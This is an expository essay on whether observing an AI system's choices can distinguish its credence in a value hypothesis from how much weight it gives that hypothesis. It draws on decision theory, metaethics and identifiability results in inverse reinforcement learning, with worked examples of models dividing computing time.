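# Can Behavioural Tests Tell an AI's Confidence in a Goal from How Much It Cares?

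## Credence and weight: the two quantities and a running example

Decision theory, the formal study of choice, explains what an agent does by how likely it thinks each possibility is and how much it cares about that possibility. Textbook cases concern uncertainty about facts, such as whether it will rain, but an agent can know all the facts and still be unsure what is worth pursuing. *Moral Uncertainty* (MacAskill, Bykvist and Ord, 2020) describes Alice, who has £20 and knows that it would buy four bed nets and protect eight children against malaria for two years. She is unsure whether she has to give the money away or may spend it on a restaurant meal, because she does not know how strong her obligations to distant strangers are.

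An AI system might be in Alice's position. Suppose it puts most of its effort into one goal. It might be nearly certain that this is the right goal, or it might have serious doubts but think that a great deal is at stake if the goal is right. Researchers who test the system by watching what it does would like to know which attitude it has, but both can produce the same behaviour.

### April and Autumn

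A post on the forum LessWrong, *Utility functions and probabilities are entangled*, illustrates the problem with two imaginary billionaires, April and Autumn. At first both give to a malaria charity. They think AI alignment research (work on making AI systems pursue the goals people intend) has a 0.001% chance of success, and that success would be as good as saving 10 billion lives. That comes to an expected 100,000 lives, fewer than the charity could save with the same money.

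Later both switch to funding alignment research. April now thinks the research has a 10% chance of working, and still values success at 10 billion lives. Autumn still puts the chance at 0.001%, but she has come to accept longtermist arguments that the far future matters greatly in ethics, and now values success at 100 trillion lives. Multiplying chance by value gives 1 billion lives for each of them, so they fund the same things. Nobody could tell from their donations that April had changed her beliefs about the world and Autumn had changed her values.

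April's 10% is the chance that a project succeeds, not the chance that a goal is worth pursuing. But Autumn's number can include uncertainty about worth. She might be sure that success is worth 100 trillion lives, or she might give a one-in-ten chance to a moral view on which it is worth a quadrillion and otherwise keep her old figure of 10 billion, which is too small to matter here. A tenth of a quadrillion is 100 trillion, so she would make the same donations either way.

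### The expected-value rule

A *value hypothesis* is a claim about what is worth pursuing, such as "only animal suffering matters". An agent's *credence* in a value hypothesis is its degree of belief, from 0 to 1, that the hypothesis is correct. The *weight* of the hypothesis is how much is at stake for the agent if it is correct, on a scale common to all the hypotheses. Write $p_k$ for the credence in hypothesis $k$, $w_k$ for its weight, and $v_k(x)$ for how well option $x$ does by the standard of that hypothesis. An agent that maximises expected value chooses the $x$ that makes this sum as large as possible:

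$$\sum_k p_k\, w_k\, v_k(x)$$

The agent's choices depend on the product $p_k w_k$, which is the *effective weight* of the hypothesis. A hypothesis the agent half believes can therefore affect its choices more than one it firmly believes. Lenman (2003), in *Non-Cognitivism and the Dimensions of Evaluative Judgement*, reviews an argument by the philosopher Michael Smith and treats it as common sense that faint confidence in something of great importance sometimes outweighs great confidence in something minor, and that the reverse also happens.

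MacAskill and colleagues defend a rule of this form, which they call maximising expected choiceworthiness. An option's choiceworthiness is the strength of the reasons for it. One objection is that moral truths, if there are any, hold necessarily, so it makes no sense to speak of the chance that one is true. They reply that whether the 1,000th digit of π is a 7 is also a matter of necessity, yet someone who has not worked it out should pay up to 10 cents for a ticket that returns $1 if it is. If expected value is the right guide there, they see no reason to drop it when the uncertainty is moral.

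Ecoffet and Lehman (2020), in *Reinforcement Learning Under Moral Uncertainty*, applied the rule to artificial agents. Reinforcement learning trains an agent by giving it a numerical reward for what it does. In the simplest version of their proposal, the reward for each step is the sum of the step's scores under the various ethical theories, each multiplied by the credence in that theory. The designer sets the credences in advance. The learning algorithm receives only the total, so the agent might never represent credence and score separately, even though the designer did.

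All of this depends on the common scale. As Ecoffet and Lehman point out, if one theory measures in "utils" and another in "micro-utils", the second has far too much influence. Sometimes the right scale seems obvious. MacAskill and colleagues compare two forms of utilitarianism, the view that one should maximise total welfare. Only humans count on the first, while the second includes all sentient creatures and values an animal's life at half a human's. If a human life has the same value on both theories, a world with 100 humans and 800 animals is worth 100 on the first and 500 on the second. If we instead rescaled both theories so that the gap between the best and worst options was equal, the 100 humans would be worth only 20 on the second theory, losing four-fifths of their value because animals count too.

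Sceptics doubt that such comparisons mean anything. A theory's ranking of options and gambles fixes its numbers only up to a choice of zero and unit, so they argue that nothing makes a unit on one theory larger or smaller than a unit on another. If they are right, there is no fact about weight for a test to discover. The best reply in *Moral Uncertainty* is a case of two theories with identical rankings. Sophie used to think that her family's welfare mattered more than that of strangers, and now thinks that everyone's matters equally. She might have lowered the value she gives her family's welfare to match that of strangers, or raised the value she gives strangers' welfare to match her family's. Both changes lead to the same ranking of options, but after the second she thinks that more is at stake in all of them, and it seems possible for her to be unsure which view is correct. The case is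 persuasive for people, who can say what they have revised. Whether an AI system has a common scale for comparing stakes across theories is a further question about how the system works. The running example below assumes that it does.

### What credence is not

Several other things are called confidence. One is the belief that an action will achieve its goal, such as April's 10%. In the formula, this belief belongs inside $v_k(x)$. A model can be certain that animal suffering matters and still give a particular project a 2% chance of reducing any of it.

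Research on language models often uses "confidence" to mean consistency over repeated trials. *Evaluating the Moral Beliefs Encoded in LLMs* (Scherrer, Shi and colleagues, 2023) tested 28 models on 1,367 moral scenarios, each with two possible actions. The researchers asked each question in six forms, sampled the answers repeatedly and measured how evenly they spread over the two actions (their entropy). They treated low entropy as confidence in the preference. *Utility Engineering* (Mazeika, Yin and colleagues, 2025) likewise reports models' average confidence in preferring one state of the world to another, and found that larger models were more decisive.

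An agent can choose decisively while doubting which goal is right. An expected-value maximiser facing an all-or-nothing choice between two goals with effective weights of 0.51 and 0.49 will pick the first every time, even if it thinks the two are about equally likely to be right. *Who Gets the Kidney?* (Dickerson, Hosseini and colleagues, 2025) found that, unlike people, language models allocating donor kidneys rarely expressed indecision, even when they had the option of flipping a coin. This result is consistent with the models having doubts about which patient had the better claim, and also with their having none. Variation in a model's answers doesn't show doubt either. Scherrer and colleagues found that some models' answers to easy scenarios varied with the wording of the question.

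Confidence can also mean resistance to new information, which philosophers call robustness. In one example from MacAskill and colleagues, someone whose strong moral opinions depend on which newspaper she has just read has high credence and low robustness. In another, someone starts with a low credence that insects have rights, reads a good deal about it, and ends up with the same low credence, now much harder to shift. Robustness matters for language models too, since *Accumulating Context Changes the Beliefs of Language Models* (2025) reports that their beliefs shift as context builds up. A model may have high credence in a belief at every point in a long conversation, even as the belief changes.

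How hard an agent pushes for a goal tracks the goal's effective weight, which can change while the agent's beliefs stay the same, so it should not be treated as a measure of confidence. Ridge (2018), in *Normative certitude for expressivists*, gives up an earlier account that defined confidence in a moral judgement by the relative strength of the motivation behind it. One objection, from Krister Bykvist and Jonas Olson, is that a powerful new desire makes all the others relatively weaker, so the account implies that a person who falls in love becomes less sure of every moral judgement at once.

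### Three models, one choice

Suppose an AI model has 100 hours of computing time to divide between work on animal suffering (goal 1) and human illness (goal 2). It considers two value hypotheses: that only goal 1 is worth pursuing, and that only goal 2 is. Returns are logarithmic, with $v_k(x) = \ln x_k$, where $x_k$ is the number of hours for goal $k$. On either goal, going from 10 hours to 20 therefore achieves as much as going from 40 to 80.

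Write $e_1$ and $e_2$ for the effective weights. The model maximises $e_1 \ln x_1 + e_2 \ln x_2$ with $x_1 + x_2 = 100$. A little more time on goal $k$ adds value at the rate $e_k / x_k$, so the model should keep moving time towards the goal with the higher rate until the rates are equal. With effective weights of 0.75 and 0.25 and an even split, the rates are 0.015 and 0.005, and goal 1 should get more. At 75 and 25 hours both rates are 0.01, and no further shift helps. In general

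$$x_1 = 100 \cdot \frac{e_1}{e_1 + e_2}$$

Three quite different models arrive at this split.

| | Credence (goal 1 / goal 2) | Weight (goal 1 / goal 2) | Effective weight | Hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 0.75 / 0.25 | 1 / 1 | 0.75 / 0.25 | 75 / 25 |
| Model B | 0.5 / 0.5 | 1.5 / 0.5 | 0.75 / 0.25 | 75 / 25 |
| Model D | no doubt between them | 0.75 / 0.25, fixed | 0.75 / 0.25 | 75 / 25 |

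Model A thinks animal suffering is probably the right goal, and that equally much is at stake either way. Model B thinks it is a toss-up whether animal suffering is the right goal, but that three times as much is at stake if it is. Model D (for "decided") is a *settled pluralist*, which has no doubts about its values and cares about both goals in fixed proportions. In the rule's notation, it has a single value hypothesis, with credence 1, that weights the two goals three to one.

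Model D can be pulled in two directions without being ignorant of anything, though it may look undecided. Ridge quotes the philosopher Stephen Schiffer on a parallel case. Sally hesitates to call Tom bald because he is a borderline case, but she doesn't think she is missing any fact about his hair. Likewise, Model D gives 25 hours to human illness but, unlike A and B, is not insuring itself against a mistake about what matters.

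Because returns diminish logarithmically, an observer can infer the ratio of the two effective weights, three to one, from how a model divides its hours. If returns were proportional to hours, any model with a larger effective weight for goal 1 would give that goal all 100 hours, and the observer would learn only which weight was larger. Even the ratio does not distinguish the models, and choosing other numbers would not help. Expected utility multiplies beliefs and utilities, as *Sensitivity to Subjective Expected Utility Maximization* (2026) notes in a study of language models' decisions, so a change in one can cancel a change in the other.

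Tests of actual models have the same ambiguity. *Speciesism in AI* (2025) found that language models nearly always chose to save one human over several animals, a stronger preference than adults or children showed. Yet all but one scored well below the human average on a questionnaire about speciesist attitudes. A model could make those rescue choices because it doubts that animals matter, or because it is sure they matter but gives them little weight.

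An auditor, whose job is to find out what a model's goals are before people rely on it, has practical reasons to want to know which of the three models is being tested. First, argument about which goal is right can sway A and B, which treat the question as open, but not D, which treats it as settled. Second, the accuracy of a confidence report depends on which model makes it. If the model says it is 75% confident in the case for animal suffering, A is telling the truth, B is overstating its belief, and D is reporting a doubt it does not have. *When Agents Say One Thing and Do Another* (2026) develops a test of whether the beliefs a language model reports are the ones it acts on. Third, the models need different retraining. Suppose the developer wants an even split of the hours. Setting A's credences to 0.5 each would achieve this, but B already has those credences and still chooses 75/25.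 With B's weights unchanged, its credence in goal 1 would have to fall to 0.25, since 0.25 × 1.5 equals 0.75 × 0.5. With D, the developer would have to change the weights themselves.

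## Why choices reveal only the product

Models A, B and D divide their hours the same way because they have the same effective weights. No set of options can reveal the difference between A and B as long as both models maximise expected value.

### The proof

Start with an agent that has credences $p_k$ and weights $w_k$. Choose any other credences $q_k$, provided that each is above zero and that they sum to 1, and give a second agent these credences together with the weights $p_k w_k / q_k$. The second agent's value for an option $x$ is

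$$\sum_k q_k \cdot \frac{p_k w_k}{q_k} \cdot v_k(x) = \sum_k p_k\, w_k\, v_k(x)$$

The $q_k$ cancel, so both agents give every option the same total and rank any two options in the same order. This also holds for gambles, since $v_k(x)$ can stand for a gamble's average score by the standard of hypothesis $k$. The two agents are therefore *observationally equivalent* for tests in which someone offers options and records what the agent picks, which means that they would produce the same data in every such test.

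If we replace Model A's credences with 0.5 and 0.5, its weights become 1.5 and 0.5, which gives us Model B. More extreme credences also work, such as 0.01 in goal 1 and 0.99 in goal 2, which give weights of 75 and about 0.25. This model is 99% sure that human illness is the only thing worth working on, but it still spends 75 of its 100 hours on animal suffering.

Credences of 0.5 each would also fit any other division of the hours, given suitable weights. Baccelli (2021), in *Expected Utility in 3D*, makes the same point about the standard theory of choice under uncertainty: one can describe all the agents it covers as having the same beliefs, however differently they behave. So a 75/25 split is compatible with any credence in goal 1 between 0 and 1.

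Choices can fix only half as many numbers as there are unknowns. With $K$ hypotheses there are $K-1$ free credences, because the credences must sum to 1, and $K-1$ relative weights, because multiplying every weight by the same number changes no choice. That makes $2(K-1)$ unknowns, but choices can fix only the $K-1$ independent ratios between effective weights. With two hypotheses, an auditor needs two numbers and gets only the three-to-one ratio. With ten hypotheses, the auditor needs eighteen numbers and gets nine.

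Collecting more choices makes the estimates of the ratios more precise, but it doesn't separate credence from weight. Statisticians and economists call this a problem of *identification*. A quantity is identified if enough data of a given kind would determine its value uniquely under stated assumptions. Under the expected-value rule, choices identify relative effective weights, but not the credences or weights that make them up.

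### What choices do fix

The substitution changes the weights but leaves each $v_k$ unchanged, so a patient observer can still learn a good deal about an agent's values. With enough variety in the options, for example, the observer could work out that returns on each goal are logarithmic.

Baccelli points out that choices leave an agent's beliefs almost entirely open but settle most of what decision theorists want to know about its desires, including how it ranks prizes and how averse it is to risk. They don't reveal how much a prize is worth to the agent in one state of the world compared with another. Decision theorists who only want to measure desires can usually do without that comparison, but an auditor needs it, because when the states are value hypotheses, that comparison is the weight.

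An agent's choices may not show which hypotheses it takes seriously. Nihilism, for example, is the view that nothing is worth pursuing. If it is correct, all options are equally good, so it adds the same amount to each option's expected value and never affects a choice. A model with a credence of 0.9 in nihilism, 0.075 in goal 1 and 0.025 in goal 2, and equal weights for the two goals, would divide its hours 75/25 like the other models. In Baccelli's terms, an observer can't use choices to distinguish a state with zero probability from a state in which all prizes have the same utility. The observer can conclude only that a hypothesis that affects the agent's choices has a credence above 0, and that one that doesn't has a credence below 1 if the agent has any preferences.

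### The condition behind unique probabilities

A theorem in Leonard Savage's *The Foundations of Statistics* (1954) seems to show the opposite. Savage considered an agent choosing between acts, each of which leads to some prize in every possible state of the world. If the agent's choices satisfy certain axioms, one can describe the agent as maximising expected utility, and only one set of probabilities fits the description. The theorem therefore seemed to extend *revealed preference*, the method of inferring preferences from choices alone, to beliefs.

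Baccelli (2019), in *The Problem of State-Dependent Utility*, explains that this reading is wrong because the same choices can fit different probabilities if the value of a prize depends on which event happens. Suppose that, for any two prizes $x$ and $y$, an agent is indifferent between getting $x$ if an event happens and $y$ if it doesn't, and getting $y$ if it happens and $x$ if it doesn't. The agent might give the event a probability of 1/2 and value each prize the same either way. Or it might give the event a probability of 1/3, and value every prize at 3/2 of its usual utility if the event happens and at 3/4 if it doesn't. It would be indifferent in exactly the same cases, since 1/3 × 3/2 and 2/3 × 3/4 both equal 1/2.

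The second agent has *state-dependent utility*, meaning that the same prize has a different utility in different states. Savage's probabilities are unique only among descriptions that rule this out. Two of his axioms are meant to keep utility the same across states. One requires the agent to rank prizes in the same order in every state to which it gives some probability. The other requires that the size of the prize not affect which event the agent would rather bet on. The agent with the probability of 1/3 satisfies both, because multiplying all utilities in a state by a positive number preserves their order. Stricter axioms of the same kind would not distinguish the two agents, because they always make the same choices.

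*A Theory of Bayesian Decision Making* traces the uniqueness of the probabilities in Savage's theorem to the assumption that an act giving the same prize in every state also has the same utility in every state. The axioms do not imply this assumption, and no behaviour could confirm it. A prize that satisfies it is a *constant prize*, worth the same to the agent whichever state or hypothesis turns out to be true.

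Frank Ramsey tried in the 1920s to start from an "ethically neutral" event, one that the agent does not care about either way. If prizes are worth the same whether or not the event happens, indifference between the two bets above does show a probability of 1/2. Baccelli objects that assuming such an event exists largely means assuming the problem is already solved.

In 1963, Francis Anscombe and Robert Aumann combined bets with unknown odds, such as on a horse race, with lotteries with known odds, such as on a roulette wheel. Known odds make it easier to measure utility. If an agent is indifferent between a certain prize and a 40% chance of a better one (otherwise nothing), the first is worth 40% of the second. But this only compares prizes within one state, such as a particular horse winning. If the agent cares twice as much about every prize in that state, the 40% stays the same, so the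 comparison does not reveal the doubling. Anscombe and Aumann's probabilities are therefore unique on the same condition as Savage's.

Several economists noticed the difficulty from the 1960s onwards, and Mark Schervish, Teddy Seidenfeld and Joseph Kadane explained it in full in 1990, using an example of bets in dollars and yen. One can replace the probability $p(s)$ of each state with any other positive probability $q(s)$ without changing any choice, if one also multiplies the utility of every prize in that state by $p(s)/q(s)$. This is the substitution from the proof above, with states in place of value hypotheses.

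The condition may do little harm for ordinary bets, because ten pounds is worth about the same to most people whether or not it rains tomorrow. It is much less plausible for value hypotheses, because an hour's work on animal suffering is worth a great deal if animal suffering matters and nothing if it doesn't. An analyst could still impose a version of the condition by assuming that the stakes are equal under both hypotheses, but would then conclude that Models A, B and D all have a credence of 0.75 in goal 1, which is true only of A.

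### Coherent choice without separate beliefs

Herman Rubin's 1987 axioms omit the condition. Bayesian agents maximise expected utility using their own probabilities, and Rubin wanted to know whether axioms weaker than Savage's would allow a consistent alternative. According to *Rationality in Rubin's Sense* (Wechsler, 1991), his axioms allow no such alternative, but they don't separate utility from probability either.

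Rubin began with what an agent would choose from each set of options, allowing it to randomise. The axioms require the agent to be able to choose from any set of up to three options, and to keep its choice when options it did not choose are removed. If chance decides which of several problems the agent will face, its choice in each must not depend on the others. Two further axioms deal with infinite sets and continuity. The last axiom is equivalent to Savage's sure-thing principle, under which an agent that would prefer one option to another whether or not some event happens should also prefer it when it doesn't know whether the event will happen.

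An agent that satisfies these axioms has a utility function for each state, and its overall utility is a weighted sum of them. The weights need not be probabilities, because the unit of each utility function is arbitrary. Multiplying the function for state $i$ by any positive number only changes its unit, so the weight on each function mixes a probability with a choice of unit. Rubin compared this with adding up the utilities of different people. If nobody can compare two people's utility scales, it is just as unclear how to compare one person's scales in two states.

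Wechsler reports Rubin's view that an agent can be coherent, and even count as Bayesian, without having separate probabilities and utilities. If so, an AI system's coherent choices are evidence that it has something like effective weights, but they do not show that it also has credences.

Richard Jeffrey's decision theory, for which Ethan Bolker supplied the main theorem, allows less freedom than Savage's but still some. The agent ranks propositions, such as "it rains and I have an umbrella", instead of gambles, and can have expected values for everything without an underlying utility function (see the forum post *probability is real and value is complex*). A proposition's desirability is the average desirability of the ways it could be true, weighted by their probabilities. Steele and Stefánsson (2020) point out in *Notes to Decision Theory* that the agent's preferences do not determine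 a single probability function.

To see why, write $P(A)$ for the probability of a proposition and $V(A)$ for its desirability, measured so that a proposition certain to be true has desirability 0. For any number $c$ small enough to keep $1 + cV(A)$ positive, one can change both at once:

$$P'(A) = P(A)\,(1 + cV(A)), \qquad V'(A) = \frac{V(A)}{1 + cV(A)}$$

The product of probability and desirability stays the same, and $V'$ ranks propositions in the same order as $V$. Suppose an agent thinks that a good outcome with desirability 1 and a bad outcome with desirability −1 are equally likely. With $c = 0.5$, the transformation produces a second agent with the same preferences, which gives the good outcome a probability of 3/4 and a desirability of 2/3, and the bad outcome a probability of 1/4 and a desirability of −2.

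The new probabilities are more constrained than in Savage's theory, where they can be anything, because they have to change together with desirability. But the extra information comes from how the agent ranks propositions it may be unable to make true, for example whether it would be better news that animal suffering matters or that it doesn't. Someone who only watches what the agent does can't observe these rankings.

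### The Weighted Value Theorem

Riedener (2021), in *Uncertain Values*, proves a similar result for uncertainty about values themselves. In one example, Raphael has a pill that could relieve either Martha's mild headache or the much greater pain of a donkey called Baldwin. He is unsure whether to accept a speciesist theory, which favours Martha, or a non-speciesist one, which favours Baldwin. Riedener asks which option is better given this uncertainty.

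The theorem assumes that the agent can answer such questions about a very wide range of options, including some that nobody could offer. In one of these, a person suffers if the first theory is true and an animal suffers if the second is. Each option specifies what would happen under each theory, but not how likely the theories are.

The agent's overall ranking and the ranking given by each theory must satisfy four axioms from John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern:

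- Completeness: for any two options, one is at least as good as the other.
- Transitivity: if one option is at least as good as a second, and the second is at least as good as a third, then the first is at least as good as the third.
- Independence: if one option is better than another, it remains better when one mixes each of them, in the same proportions, with a chance of some third option.
- Continuity: no option is so good or so bad that even the tiniest chance of it outweighs everything else.

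A fifth axiom, the Pareto Condition, connects the two kinds of ranking. If two options are equally good on every theory, the agent must rank them equally. If one is at least as good on every theory and better on some, the agent must rank it higher. The condition is reasonable only for theories the agent hasn't ruled out completely.

Given these axioms, each theory $k$ has a utility function $u_k$, and the agent ranks options by the plain sum

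$$\sum_k u_k(x)$$

The functions can be changed only by multiplying them all by the same positive number and adding a constant to each, so the theorem fixes how much influence each theory has relative to the others. But the formula contains no probabilities. In the running example, $u_1(x)$ is $0.75 \ln x_1$, and the theorem doesn't determine whether the 0.75 is a credence, a weight, or a product of the two. As Riedener explains, a theory might have its influence because it is very probable, or because it is improbable but assigns large values.

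Riedener calls the resulting rule Weighted Value Maximisation and considers it a real alternative to maximising expected value, though a less attractive one if credences are available. Riedener obtains credences by adding judgements about what would be better given stipulated odds for the theories.

Completeness is the hardest of the axioms to accept. Suppose one theory counts only pleasure and pain, and another holds that breaking a promise is bad in itself. Riedener doubts that there must be an exact number of hangnails that would be as bad, on the first theory, as a broken promise is on the second. A version of the theorem without completeness gives a range of possible weights. It also raises the same problem in a new form, since either rough comparability between theories or imprecise credences could lead an agent to leave two options unranked. Riedener rules out the second explanation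 by assuming that credences are precise.

### Whether there is anything to separate

If no choice could distinguish Model A from Model B, perhaps they do not really differ. On this view, only effective weight is real, and splitting it into credence and weight is just a way of describing it.

Michael Smith's 2002 paper "Evaluation, Uncertainty and Motivation" argues that certitude, importance and robustness are separate parts of people's value judgements. Certitude corresponds to credence, importance corresponds to weight, and robustness, as before, is resistance to new information. Makins (2021), in *Attitudinal Ambivalence*, illustrates the first two. We may be more confident that it is right to save a drowning child than that we should give most of our wealth to charities overseas, which is a difference in certitude. We may be equally confident that lying and torture are wrong but think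 torture much worse, which is a difference in importance.

Smith used these distinctions to attack non-cognitivism, the view that moral judgements are attitudes more like desires than beliefs. Desires seem to have only strength and stability. Stability can account for robustness, which leaves strength to account for both certitude and importance. But strength alone can't distinguish a firm judgement that honesty is slightly good from a hesitant judgement that it is extremely good. An agent with only such desires would have effective weights but no credences.

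Smith considered whether desires about desires could separate certitude from importance. Certitude might be the strength of someone's desire to have a particular desire, and importance the strength of the desire they want to have. Lenman reports Smith's objection that it seems arbitrary which strength should stand for which feature. Smith also objects that a desire someone only wishes to have does not move them, so importance would have no effect on what they do.

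Lenman himself answers that non-cognitivists can appeal to beliefs about a cleverer, fully informed version of oneself. To judge that you should keep promises is to want to keep them because you believe your improved self would want you to. Certitude is how confident you are that your improved self would want this, and importance is how strongly your improved self would want it. For example, Lenman is quite sure that his improved self would like him to give up smoking, but has no idea whether it thinks he should get married.

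Ridge (2003), in *Certitude, Importance and Robustness for Non-Cognitivists*, proposes something similar, with an ideal adviser whose character depends on the speaker's attitudes. For one person the adviser must be altruistic, and for another it must respect the word of God. Someone might be much less sure that their ideal adviser would approve of pleasure than that it would approve of knowledge, but think that if it did approve of pleasure, it would do so more strongly. It could then make sense to choose knowledge.

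Both answers accept that there are two quantities, and locate credence in ordinary beliefs about what somebody would want. They have difficulty with doubt about who the ideal adviser is. Ridge concedes that the account has trouble with confidence in one's conception of the good, but replies that common sense may not recognise degrees of confidence at that level. This is a reasonable defence of an account of everyday moral talk. But "only animal suffering matters" looks very much like a conception of the good, so the account has trouble in the case where an auditor most needs an answer.

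Andrew Sepielli in 2012 and Julia Staffel in 2019 tried to represent certitude and importance without beliefs. According to Makins, both build on Mark Schroeder's idea that a moral judgement involves both an ordinary attitude, such as blame, and a further attitude of "being for" blaming. The strength of the second attitude can then represent certitude, while the degree of blame represents importance. In 2018 Ridge classed Sepielli's theory among those that explain confidence by motivation, and argued that such theories have trouble explaining what complete certainty would be, because credence cannot exceed 1 but there is no limit to how strong a desire can be.

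Makins instead looks for the missing structure in ordinary desires, which can conflict. Psychologists used to measure attitudes on a single scale from negative to positive. In 1972 K. J. Kaplan proposed measuring the positive and negative sides separately, which distinguishes people who feel strongly both ways from people who don't care. Makins calls an agent ambivalent if it has motivating reasons for incompatible options. The stronger and more evenly balanced those reasons are, the more ambivalent the agent is. Jean-Paul Sartre's student, who could not decide whether to join the Free French Forces or stay with his mother, was ambivalent in this sense. Makins argues that ambivalence can play the role of moral doubt, and cites studies of diet, smoking and drug use in which ambivalent attitudes predicted behaviour less well than unambivalent ones.

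This may describe Sartre's student better than a credence would, but it gives no way to tell the three models apart. All three are equally motivated to work on animal suffering, and equally motivated to work on human illness, so by Makins's definition they are equally ambivalent. A non-cognitivist who accepts this account of doubt should probably agree that there is nothing further to separate.

One reason to disagree is that beliefs do more than guide choices. Riedener discusses a case from Lina Eriksson and Alan Hájek, in which a Zen monk is indifferent among all things but still believes some of them more firmly than others. Riedener also discusses David Christensen's point that a low opinion of oneself can explain sadness or a poor performance in a competition. If beliefs have effects like these, two agents could make all the same choices and still differ in their beliefs. Riedener accepts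 that beliefs have many such effects, but doubts that the effects always determine how strongly someone believes something. If one theory has more influence on someone's considered judgements and another has more influence on their emotional reactions, there may be no fact about which theory they believe more.

Ridge's 2018 paper describes a view, associated with David Lewis and Donald Davidson, on which having a certain credence just means that the best interpretation of the agent assigns it. On this view, if the interpretation had to fit only the agent's choices, A and B would tie, and there would be no fact about which description was correct. If it also had to fit what the agent says and how it changes its mind, one description could be better than the other.

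Riedener separates credence from weight mainly because credences can be assessed against evidence. Suppose someone's judgements give a speciesist theory a great deal of influence. If all we had was a combined weight, we could object that the influence was too great. If part of that influence is a credence, we can also object that the person believes the theory more firmly than the evidence supports, and so hold moral theories to the same standards as other beliefs. Riedener admits that the distinction matters less than it first appears to, because the axioms already determine which sets of judgements are coherent.

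This reason applies to Models A and B but not to Model D. A's credence of 0.75 is a mistake if it is too high for the evidence, but no evidence about which goal is correct could show that D's 0.75 is too high.

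## Watching the agent in many environments: inverse reinforcement learning

The proof above concerns an observer who offers an agent options and records what it picks. An auditor of an AI system can often do more, by running the system in many simulated environments and watching everything it does. *Inverse reinforcement learning* (IRL) is the branch of machine learning that infers an agent's reward function from its behaviour. Many reward functions can explain what an agent does in a single environment, but two suitably different environments can be enough to determine the reward almost completely. Changing the environment still does not separate credence from weight, because an agent with doubts about its values acts on a reward in which the two are already multiplied together.

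### States, actions and rewards

At each step the environment is in some *state* $s$ and the agent takes an *action* $a$. The *transition function* $T(s' \mid s,a)$ gives the probability that the next state will be $s'$, and the *reward function* $R(s,a)$ gives the number the agent receives for the step. The agent multiplies a reward that is $t$ steps away by $\gamma^t$, where the discount factor $\gamma$ lies between 0 and 1, so later rewards count for less. A *policy* $\pi$ gives the agent's action in each state, or its probability of taking each action. The return of a policy is the total discounted reward it can expect:

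$$J(\pi; R) = \mathbb{E}_\pi\left[\sum_t \gamma^t R(s_t, a_t)\right]$$

Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) infers a reward function from a policy, whereas ordinary reinforcement learning starts with a reward function and looks for a policy with a high return. IRL is useful when people can demonstrate what they want more easily than they can write it down. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Rawat and Rust, 2026) reports that the largest published application learned travellers' route preferences from 110 million Google Maps trips and improved the quality of recommended routes by 16–24%.

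### Why one policy fits many rewards

If the reward is the same everywhere, all policies have the same return, so every policy is optimal. Amin and Singh (2016) point out in *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* that an observer who knows only that an agent behaves optimally can therefore never rule out a constant reward, however many environments the agent acts in. Adding a constant to the reward, or multiplying it by a positive number, also leaves optimal behaviour unchanged. Amin and Singh consider these changes harmless because, on their view, two reward functions that produce the same behaviour in every possible environment describe the same incentives.

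*Potential-based shaping*, which Andrew Ng and colleagues described in 1999, is more troublesome. Choose any function $h$ that assigns a number to each state, and define a new reward:

$$R_h(s,a) = R(s,a) + \gamma \sum_{s'} T(s' \mid s,a)\, h(s') - h(s)$$

This change to the reward subtracts $h(s)$ when the agent leaves state $s$ and adds, on average, $\gamma h(s')$ for the state $s'$ it enters. Over time these terms cancel. The first step adds $\gamma h(s_1)$ for entering $s_1$, and the next step subtracts $h(s_1)$, which discounting reduces to $\gamma h(s_1)$. Only the first subtraction, $h(s_0)$, remains, and it depends only on where the agent started. The return of every policy falls by the same amount, so the best policy does not change.

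Shaping makes it hard to tell whether an agent values being in a state or values what it can reach from there. Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021), in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, prove that the ambiguity is total in a single environment. They study agents that receive a bonus for varied behaviour (entropy regularisation), which leads them to take every action sometimes and better actions exponentially more often. An observer can pick any numbers for how good each state is for the agent in the long run, and exactly one reward function will fit both those numbers and the agent's policy.

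Rawat and Rust count the unknowns when the observer also has to work out the agent's discount factor and what it expects its actions to lead to. With $|S|$ states and $|A|$ actions, they count

$$1 + |S|(|A|-1) + |S|^2|A|$$

unknown parameters, while a policy supplies only $|S|(|A|-1)$ numbers. For two states and two actions, that is $1 + 2 + 8 = 11$ unknowns. The policy supplies 2 numbers, the probability of the first action in each state. The 8 includes every transition probability, although half of them follow from the rest because probabilities sum to 1, and the 2 leaves out one reward per state. Counting all four rewards and only the four independent probabilities gives 9 unknowns, which is still far more than 2.

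Even if the observer knows the discount factor and the transitions, four rewards are unknown and the policy gives only two numbers. The two missing numbers are the values of $h$ in the two states. One way to determine them is to assume that the reward for one action in each state is known. Rawat and Rust warn that if this assumption is wrong, the estimated rewards will be wrong too, even though they fit the agent's behaviour perfectly.

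### What more environments buy

The refund in the shaping formula depends on the transition function, so if the transitions change and the agent's reward stays the same, the tolls and refunds no longer cancel. Reward functions that fitted equally well before then predict different behaviour.

Amin and Singh illustrate this with a maze in which an agent always takes the shortest path to square $x$. Perhaps only $x$ is rewarding, or perhaps square $y$ is somewhat rewarding too and the agent passes through it whenever that adds no steps. An experimenter can find out which by moving the walls. In one layout, the agent goes to $y$ when $x$ is at least 11 steps away and $y$ is at most 4, which also gives some idea of how much less $y$ is worth.

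Their main theorem assumes that the agent acts optimally, that its reward depends only on the state, and that the experimenter sees its whole policy and can set the transitions at will. The experimenter first finds the best and worst states by letting the agent choose between pairs of states, which halves the list of candidates each time. In every other state, the agent then chooses between staying where it is and taking a gamble between the best and worst states. The experimenter adjusts the odds of the gamble until the agent is indifferent, and so learns where each state falls between the worst and the best. This recovers the agent's reward up to a choice of zero and unit. The number of experiments grows only with the logarithm of $d/\varepsilon$, where $d$ is the number of states and $\varepsilon$ the error allowed. Anscombe and Aumann's roulette lotteries measure utility in much the same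 way.

Few experimenters have that much control, so Amin and Singh also tested what someone could learn by moving walls in a ten-by-ten grid. One square had a reward of 10, five had a reward of 1 and the rest had none. The best method that used a single maze misjudged the reward of at least one square by more than 5.

Cao and colleagues show that, for agents of the noisy kind described above, an agent's policies in two environments are enough to determine its reward up to an added constant. The agent must have the same reward in both environments, and the observer must know the transitions, the discount factors and how noisy the agent is. The environments must also differ enough that no shaping term in one is a shaping term in the other, apart from constants. They can differ in their discount factors instead of their transitions.

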